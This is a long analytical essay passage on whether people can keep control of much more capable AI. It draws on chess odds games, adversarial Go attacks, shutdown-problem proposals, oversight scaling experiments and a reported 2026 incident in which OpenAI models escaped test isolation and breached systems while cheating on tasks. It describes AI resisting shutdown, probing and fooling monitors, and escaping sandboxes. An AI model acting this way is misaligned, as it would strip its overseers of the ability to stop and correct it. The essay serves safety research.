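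Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an even larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player who beat it over a series of fast games. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize, but he had a losing record on his first day. The table also includes the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's matches, as reported in Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

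| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Pace | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Fast | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Fast | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Mostly fast | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | Slow | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | Fast | Lost 14–20 |

Extra time helped the humans a great deal. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. By the Elo formula, a gain of almost 600 points raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 97%. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, a slow match would be even for a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 in a slow match at knight odds,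 with one game to play (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). A large advantage in resources and plenty of time can therefore make up for an enormous difference in skill.

But the humans had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents made a serious mistake. An institution that holds all the keys could similarly lose its advantage through a series of small concessions that each seemed reasonable.

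Leela also needed practice at playing with a handicap, because general strength was not enough. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that in early tests the ordinary networks played much worse when important pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a network trained specifically for such games then played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. A misaligned AI might likewise be bad at resisting levers until it had practised, which is a reason to limit its opportunities to practise.

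Some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, so even a perfect engine could at best draw from that position. The value of intelligence in chess therefore depends on which pieces are left, and outside chess it probably depends on which levers are available. But chess pieces are fixed at the start and visible to both players, whereas an AI could acquire resources during the contest, conceal what it has or persuade an opponent to hand something over. People could also use tools that the chess matches prohibited. A grandmaster with an extra rook and their own engine would almost certainly beat Leela.

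### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

In the board game Go, far less capable programs have beaten superhuman ones without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat them. The best-known of these programs got KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones and lose it. This program still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

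These results are evidence that the more capable side doesn't always win. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat a program that beats KataGo. A single rating can't represent this cycle, so a large average advantage doesn't rule out a specific weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit.

The weakness was also hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

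- **Training on examples of the trick.** KataGo's developers did this, and the original attacker stopped winning. A retrained attacker still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the final attacker won 42% of games at the same setting, although its training had taken only about a quarter of the defender's computing power.
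- **A different type of neural network.** The new program reached roughly the level of top humans but lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program that had been through the nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any attack that stayed the same, but the defenders lost because the attackers could adapt.

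This could help either the overseers or the AI. People might find a trick that reliably stops a superhuman AI, and they would have the same advantage as Wang and colleagues, because developers can run copies of their own model as often as they like. But an AI could also look for such weaknesses in the programs that monitor it. The AI is usually the attacker, because a means of oversight fails if any one of its steps fails, and the attacker had the easier job in these experiments.

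The attacks were easier in Go for reasons that may not apply to either human overseers or a misaligned AI. The attacking programs could lose as many practice games as they needed without consequence, against an opponent that never learned from them, never hid how it would play and couldn't act outside the game. People who practised on copies of a misaligned AI would learn little if the copies behaved differently whenever they suspected a test. The AI might also notice what people were trying and change its behaviour. An AI probing its overseers' defences would face a similar difficulty if they recorded its failed attempts and repaired the weaknesses before it could use them.

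## Levers that work because the system does not resist

KataGo and the programs that beat it were all playing to win. The argument from superiority also assumes an opponent. Its motive premise is that a misaligned AI has reason to resist every lever. If people could build AIs without that reason, a wide capability gap would matter much less. An AI could be very good at hiding and persuasion and still let people switch it off, because it would have nothing to gain from stopping them.

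### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent AIs would share several "basic drives", whatever goals their builders had given them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, explains the idea with a runner who wants to finish a marathon and adopts subgoals (or instrumental goals) such as buying shoes and building stamina. Survival is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee disables its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

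The argument that an AI will resist shutdown assumes that it chooses actions for their expected effect on its goals, and that it expects to achieve more by staying on. A robot whose only goal was to deliver coffee has no reason to protect its off switch once it has done so. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an AI may have many goals, and that survival can help with one while harming others. If one of its goals is to respect people's wishes, a request to shut down changes what it prefers. He compares this with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. A request is also evidence that people foresee a catastrophe, which would set back many goals.

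Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that every capable AI would resist shutdown, but they apply least to a misaligned one. An AI that cares only about making paperclips would take a shutdown request as evidence that people are about to reduce the number of paperclips. The objections therefore bear more on how likely people are to build such an AI than on what it would do.

Mathematical results leave similar room for doubt. Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a tendency across most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

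A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, is more useful for finding a way around the problem. Under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. This suggests three ways to build an AI that doesn't resist shutdown. Designers could make it value the two prospects exactly equally, remove its preference between them, or deliberately make it prefer shutdown. Researchers have proposed all three, but the best-known proposal instead makes the AI unsure of its goal.

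### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let them. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can bypass its human overseer and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

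Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that only the human knows which. The robot's expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

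0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

which is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. In general, if the action is good with a probability *p* of at least one half, deferring is better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*.

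| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot therefore defers only while it expects people to make fewer mistakes than it would. As the capability gap widens, a better-informed AI has less to learn from people, so its incentive to defer shrinks and could probably disappear, even though the AI in the model means well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Designers could make the AI less confident than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has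 many options.

A misaligned AI that is certain of its goal has no incentive to defer. Suppose it values its plan at 10 and thinks people would stop the plan with probability *s*. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − *s*), so deferring is worse whenever *s* is above zero. The AI could learn what people want from their refusal, but it doesn't share their goal, so it treats a person at the switch only as a possible interruption.

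An AI's uncertainty helps human oversight only if the AI is uncertain about what humans need to correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. It might welcome correction about the colour, but it would have no reason to accept correction about whether to make paperclips.

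Even an AI with the right kind of uncertainty may not stay deferential. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out MIRI's objection, points out that the AI may do better by learning its true goal from observing people and then pursuing that goal itself. If the AI can disable the switch and then find out, with an error rate of *d*, whether the action is good, doing so is worth 6 − 10*d*, which beats deferring whenever *d* is below *e*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model, where the human's choice is the AI's only source of information. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the learning went wrong, even if an AI that had correctly learned what they want would do little harm by ignoring it.

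### Indifference to the button

In 2015, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues approached the problem without relying on the AI to share people's goals. They called an AI "corrigible" if it met four conditions, which Thorstad lists: it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an AI with two goals, one it follows until somebody presses the button and another it follows afterwards.

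One way to stop the AI from interfering with its shutdown button is to make shutdown and continued operation equally valuable to it. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if it is shut down. Designers add a correction that credits it with 10 units if someone presses the button. This amount changes whenever the AI's expectations change. The AI then wouldn't give up even one unit to prevent a shutdown. In principle, this works for any goal, including one that conflicts with everything people want.

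But an indifferent AI has no reason to maintain the button. If repairing corroded wiring would leave it one unit worse off, it will let the wiring fail. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that such agents behave as if they were certain that nobody would ever shut them down. They have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and they make long-term investments even when an early shutdown is almost certain. Indifference can therefore satisfy the first of the four conditions, but not the requirements to repair and preserve the means of shutdown.

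People can maintain the button themselves, and an AI that gains nothing from a broken button has no reason to hinder them. This argument is fairly convincing for an AI in one building with one switch. It is much less convincing for an AI that builds other AIs, because that AI has no reason to give them buttons or to make them indifferent too.

### Preferences that ignore how long the AI runs

Thornley's own proposal removes the preference between earlier and later shutdown. He would train AIs to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown, its length is the time until shutdown, and a preference is just a reliable pattern of choice. For example, an AI that satisfies POST reliably chooses more paperclips over fewer when the trajectories are equally long, but chooses at random between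 a short trajectory and a long one.

Thornley compares the AI with a customer who gets a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't pay a dollar to bias the spin. He proves that, given some further conditions that competent agents should satisfy, an AI trained in this way won't give anything up to change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown. He calls this property neutrality.

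His main example is a badly misaligned AI that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip but make a late shutdown much more likely.

| Choice | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

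An AI that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral AI compares the totals separately for each possible shutdown time, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases. It therefore allows shutdown however much more capable it is than its overseers, even though it correctly believes that resisting would probably work.

The result holds only if resisting leaves the AI with less to put into making paperclips. Thornley thinks it almost always would, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power. But an AI might put its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site, so he recommends several separate buttons. An AI might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make many more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley replies that surviving after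 a feeble attempt would be even better evidence, so the AI would put hardly any effort into resisting. In his example, the feeble attempt raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

Neutral AIs can be reckless. Suppose an AI can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and theft makes an early shutdown 99% likely instead of 1%. A neutral AI that cares only about the money steals, because whenever shutdown comes, it will have a dollar more than if it had been honest. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down, retrain it not to steal and try again. That works for theft, but not for an act so destructive that nobody could recover from it. It also requires people to notice the problem and decide to act. A neutral AI might hide stolen money in order to keep it, even though it wouldn't use up resources hiding just to keep running.

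Thorstad objects that this kind of safety reduces performance too much. He describes an AI collecting coins in a small grid, where pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five and puts more coins within reach. A fully neutral AI presses it only half the time, however many coins it forgoes by not pressing. Thornley argues that the loss is much smaller outside such exercises, where no choice fixes the time of shutdown for certain. There, a neutral AI behaves as if it couldn't affect that time, but it can still give up $1 now for $3 later. It also wouldn't walk into traffic, because only a shutdown signal counts as shutdown, and being hit by a car would make its run worse.

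The experiments so far are encouraging but limited. Thorstad reports that Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained AIs in small grids, and that these AIs scored close to the maximum on both neutrality and Thornley's measure of usefulness, which compares only runs of equal length. The same training made four language models less likely to pay to postpone shutdown, but on the main test each still paid in at least about two-thirds of its answers.

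### AIs that want to be shut down

Designers can also make shutdown the AI's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes how Martin and colleagues did this in a mathematical model in 2016. Their agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero, so it shuts down as fast as it can. This makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

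The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed making an AI that wants to be shut down useful by offering it access to the shutdown button in exchange for completed tasks. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer also considers giving the AI ordinary work as a second goal, to pursue if it can't achieve the first. The AI does the work if its abilities are too modest to reach the button, but if it is more powerful than anyone expected, it reaches the button and shuts itself down.

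Conitzer's design puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out of it and reach the switch. For example, if people fear manipulation, the designers could let the AI reach the switch by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. These puzzles would be easier than manipulating a real person.

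Unusually, this lever should become more likely to work as the capability gap grows, up to a point, because a more capable AI is better at reaching its own off switch. The AI also takes over noticing the danger and deciding on the shutdown, two steps at which people often fail.

An AI that badly wants to be off could do enormous damage on the way. It might choose a destructive method, build other AIs to keep it off, or spend months arranging the world so that nobody can restart it. Conitzer would instruct it to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, and would make the switch so easy to reach from the inner sandbox that other methods offered no advantage. The instructions work only if the AI is trained to follow them as intended, which is a smaller version of the alignment problem that the switch was meant to guard against.

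Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme, on four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some lower set is already enough to reach the switch.
2. People test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI shuts itself down immediately.
4. People then stop building more capable AIs.

He calls the assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show where the scheme could fail. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. If ten such abilities were equally likely to appear first and the designers had provided for seven, the valve would have a 70% chance of opening in time. The second rules out large, sudden jumps in ability, which people who reject the timing premise usually expect. The fourth may be the least likely to hold. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off could strengthen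 the inner sandbox a little each time, until an AI could be dangerous while still unable to reach the switch.

Conitzer also worries that society might come to depend on an AI that later works out how to shut itself down, so he prefers puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never. He presents the valve as an addition to other safety methods, which is sensible because it can still help if the designers overlooked some dangers.

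### Whether such a lever has a floor

The capability gap matters much less if the AI never tries to defeat the lever. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought all such proposals were confused, arguing that either an AI is so superior that no clever design could constrain it, or it isn't and an ordinary off switch will do. Another correctly replied that the aim is for the AI to *want* to let people turn it off.

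A lever of this kind could therefore have a minimum success rate, however large the capability gap. Suppose that people have a 60% chance of training the AI to accept shutdown at any level of ability, and that if they succeed, they notice a problem and act on it 80% of the time. The lever would then work at least 48% of the time. But the 60% chance has to hold for AIs far more capable than any that people could safely test, and the AI has to keep accepting shutdown as it changes.

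In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a mathematical reason to doubt the first of these, which Thorstad explains. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of values that would earn it full reward in the situations it meets in training. They then consider a new situation where the AI can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For each set of values that favours shutdown, swapping how much the AI values the two outcomes produces another set that fits the training equally well. If the AI cares enough about the future, the swapped values favour staying on. The chance that it accepts shutdown is therefore at most about one half, and that chance approaches zero as more such states are added.

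Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these values are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because she has never met one before, and he points out that modern AIs also generalise from experience. This is a strong objection to the theorem but weaker evidence about shutdown at a very large gap, where the AI would face a new situation in which resistance would succeed. Developers can simulate that situation, but a capable AI may recognise the simulation, and they can't safely train it in the real situation.

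Self-modification is the other difficulty. If an AI rewrites itself or designs a successor 100 times, and each change has a 1% chance of losing the disposition, the chance that it lasts is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each change to an AI carries a 1% risk of removing its disposition not to resist, the chance that the disposition survives 500 changes is below 1%. That chance keeps falling toward zero with further changes, even if the AI never tries to defeat the lever. For it to stay above some minimum, the risk has to shrink as changes accumulate. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each change, the disposition would have at least a 98% chance of lasting indefinitely.

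The reasoning about instrumental goals helps here because it also predicts that AIs will protect their goals. Hastings-Woodhouse retells Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and goes to great lengths to avoid becoming one that burns them. An AI that valued people's ability to stop it would likewise have reason to pass that value on to its successors, which an AI that was merely indifferent to the shutdown button would lack.

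Neutral AIs fall in between. Thornley concedes that they violate a standard principle of rational choice called Independence, which says that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles shouldn't change which one an agent prefers. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) suggests that this is hard to avoid. It finds a conflict between Independence, certain gaps in an agent's preferences, and the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Agents that violate Independence can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off, so a neutral AI might have reason to change its own preferences.

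The AI might also bind its future self. In one of Thornley's examples, a coin toss decides whether a longer run will bring an extra $3 or nothing. The AI can build a robot in advance that will keep it running only if the toss is favorable. Long runs then coincide with favorable tosses more often, so their average earnings rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while short runs still earn $2. A neutral AI builds the robot if it is free. But if the robot costs $1, an AI that also weighs gains and losses across different run lengths, as Thornley recommends, does not build it.

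Thornley expects such commitments to take a lot of resources, and expects a neutral AI to make them in the way that uses the fewest, which will usually be easy for people to see. He says the same about changing its preferences or training a new AI that isn't neutral, whereas exact copies would inherit its neutrality. These expectations are reasonable for AIs close to human ability, but at larger gaps they are less secure than the basic result about resistance. Needing any resources at all, however few, is enough to deter ordinary resistance, but the robot has to take enough resources to outweigh its benefit, and a far more capable AI could probably build it with fewer.

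### Whether the AI still counts as misaligned

Thornley's paperclip AI is misaligned in the sense used here, because its goal conflicts with what its overseers want and it acts on that goal until they shut it down. So it is a counterexample to the motive premise. The robot in the off-switch game is not one, because it wants what the human wants. An AI that seeks shutdown is a borderline case, since its main goal conflicts with its owner's wish for useful work but not with anyone's wish to be able to stop it.

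Defenders of the argument from superiority can respond by limiting it to misaligned AIs that have a reason to resist. The motive premise is then true by definition, but the argument covers fewer AIs, and how many fewer depends on what developers manage to train. Defenders can also fairly say that an AI that accepts shutdown is already partly aligned. Thornley hopes that this partial alignment is much easier to achieve than full alignment, because POST is a simple condition.

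Neutrality also protects only one kind of lever, shutdown. If people cap the paperclip AI's budget or revoke its access to a factory, it makes fewer paperclips no matter when it is shut down, so it has as much reason to resist as any other misaligned AI. One dependable lever would still refute the argument from superiority, but it would protect people only from AIs whose developers had trained them to be neutral. A single developer unwilling to accept the loss of performance could build an AI that resisted shutdown.

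## What each side would count as evidence

Experiments could partly settle whether developers can train an AI to accept shutdown, and the other premises of the argument from superiority also have testable consequences. But a result changes minds only if both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean, and they have done this for very few tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most careful attempt to find such tests. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report how 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about AI worked together to find "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters,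 put it at 0.12%.

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, one of the questions most likely to change participants' minds was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown on its own. Theoretical arguments typically didn't persuade the sceptics, but a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group would worry less if there had been no such demonstration by 2030. Both groups therefore accepted the same test, although a positive finding would show that an AI can avoid shutdown but not that it has a reason to.

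### Tests for the five premises

Each side has named a test of whether such a capability gap is attainable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. The prediction will have failed if no such loop has begun by the late 2030s. Arvind Narayanan, who expects slower change, reportedly said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This comes from a second-hand account in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, and "fairly general-purpose" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the AI agents of 2026 qualify.

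A better test would be one where the two sides predict different results. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI 2027 group expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. The pace of progress after AI has taken over most of that research should therefore change one side's mind.

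The table lists tests for each premise. A test is "stated" if a party has named it or given its view of that kind of evidence, and "inferred" if it follows from a party's position but the party has not endorsed it.

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | More capable models resist shutdown more often, even after clear instructions | Resistance disappears after clear instructions, including where a model could do serious harm | Stated in part. Thorstad wants evidence from high-stakes cases. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour but give good behaviour little weight |
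| Exposure | Independent attackers find a weak step in every lever they examine | One lever withstands years of attack on all five steps | Inferred for both sides |
| Reach | Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 2030 arrives without such a finding | Stated by both groups of forecasters |
| Reach | Levers keep failing more often as the gap widens | A survival curve levels off well above zero over a wide range of gaps | Inferred for both sides |
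| Attainability | AI begins to improve itself in a rapid loop | Progress stays gradual after AI does most AI research | Prediction stated by AI Futures Project; its failure as a test is inferred |
| Attainability | A general-purpose assistant works out of the box by the end of 2026 | No such assistant appears | Stated by Narayanan, at second hand; inferred for his opponents |
| Timing | An AI hides its aims until people can barely stop it | Increasingly capable systems fail visibly, and people correct them in time | Barnett and colleagues state the second test; Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it carries over to a superintelligence |

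The exposure premise is the hardest to test fairly, because it concerns every lever. Scribner reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Defenders of the argument can cite the vulnerabilities and opponents can cite the patches, but neither is much evidence about a circuit breaker that somebody opens by hand.

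Companies also often assume that the human part of an oversight method works. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that its models could not successfully scheme, or pursue hidden aims of their own. The argument relied on the company overseeing its internal AI systems at least as well as it oversees human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company claimed to meet this standard without demonstrating it, and that organisations have suffered severe harm despite ordinary oversight. It adds that if AI helps write the monitors and logging systems, an AI could attack the oversight itself.

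People who disagree about what a measurement would prove can still agree to make it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority. Its contributors included people from MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several governments. The paper also suggests that competitors may find it in their own interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds. A threshold that both MIRI and the companies accepted would be more useful than another estimate from either.

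### A measured decline in oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight, with each model playing both roles against the others. They calculated two Elo ratings for every model in each game, one as overseer and one as the overseen. They then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

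| Game | The overseer's task | Whom general ability helped more | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI under control | The overseer | 9.4% |

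Debate has by far the highest figure partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. As the gap grows, the estimated success rate settles near that level. This is a floor in the sense used here, but it is useless because it only reflects the choice between two answers. A measured floor is reassuring only if it is clearly above the success rate of guessing.

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Debate and Wargames, the overseen side hardly improved as models became more capable. This is encouraging for anyone who can make the overseers stronger, but it also means weak overseers are at a serious disadvantage. A 400-point gap between two weak models may therefore have a different effect from the same gap between two strong ones, and a single survival curve would not show the difference.

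The estimates already assume that people split the gap into the best number of steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. The chess curves used earlier help to explain when this works. With the plain Elo curve, direct oversight across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed only

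0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 6%

of the time. With a 400-point head start, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed

0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58%

of the time. Chains of overseers therefore help those who already have an advantage at equal ability, but they can make matters worse for those who don't.

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the success rates at a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and assumed that the lines continue without levelling off. Their own theory allows for levelling off, and they observed it in a simple counting game once models had found the perfect strategy. By leaving it out of the extrapolation, they assumed an answer to the main question here, whether a survival curve eventually levels off.

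The models were also told to play roles. Engels and colleagues point out that an AI that can describe a clever plan in a game might not be able to carry it out. Their results are good evidence that the effect of a gap varies greatly from task to task, but weak evidence about the chance of stopping a real system and no evidence about cutting off its electricity.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested how well monitoring models of three sizes could detect another model's cheating from its written reasoning. Larger monitors did better, although the largest was not much better than one about a fifth of its size. Stronger models were harder to catch, apparently because they wrote more convincing reasoning. Both results are what one would expect if the capability gap affects oversight.

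*The Oversight Gap* (2026), the most closely related work from that year, found a weakness that the capability gap does not seem to explain. It compared the scores of nine language models acting as safety monitors with the best score the available evidence allowed. When the evidence was enough for a perfect score, the monitors fell short by 39 points on average and did little better than chance. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points. More capable models did not do detectably better, though a comparison of nine models could have revealed only a large effect.

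A 20-line program could do the necessary check perfectly. Giving seven of the models a procedure to follow raised their average score from 58.9% to 83.8%, so the monitors had mostly lacked instructions rather than ability. People who relied on such a monitor could therefore miss a problem at any capability gap, including none, and a more capable monitor might not help.

Nobody has a comparable curve for a working organisation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could increase this difference by producing more code than people can review, or reduce it by giving them better review tools. The paper also separates the ability to oversee from the oversight that happens, since an organisation may have enough staff and tools but neglect to use them. OpenAI provided an example in the summer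 of 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

People who accept the argument from superiority can point out that safeguards failed in the Hugging Face intrusion even though the capability gap was far from unbounded. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that American lawmakers have cited the incident as evidence that AI can evade human control. Opponents of the argument can reply that people found the problem, stopped it and studied it. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, its security staff would have received an alert more than a day before the intrusion began.

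An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the June alert did not stop the test. Of the five steps of a lever, the decision step therefore failed, even though somebody had noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

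OpenAI's first repair did not last either. On 5 July its security team opened an investigation, closed the weaknesses it knew about and later let testing resume. By 8 July the models had regained internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, after its own security alert and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised access.

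The incident was mostly a failure to share information and act on it, which a much less capable system could also have exposed. The leaders who handled the July investigation did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. The incident therefore supports the exposure premise better than the reach premise. The models needed considerable skill to get as far as they did, but it is hard to say how much they would still have achieved if people had responded promptly to the first warning.

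OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring also deserves some caution. The company had working monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests, so switching them on might have helped a great deal. However, its investigators improved the monitoring with hindsight, using the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor that recognises last July's behaviour may miss new kinds, just as the defended Go programs resisted old attacks but lost to new ones. Somebody would also have to act on an alarm for a day's warning to be useful.

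The incident is ambiguous evidence about motive. The models were mainly trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, which is misbehaviour but differs from trying to stay switched on. OpenAI found that some of them recognised the activity as wrong and declined to take part. It also found that the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems in this kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Ordinary safeguards therefore reduced the misbehaviour, at least at the present capability gap.

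Responses to the incident bear on the timing premise. OpenAI did not ignore the warning. It paused some training, moved staff to safety work and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run of this type. The political response is weaker evidence than it looks. The incident gave sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act an example, but the bill's draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

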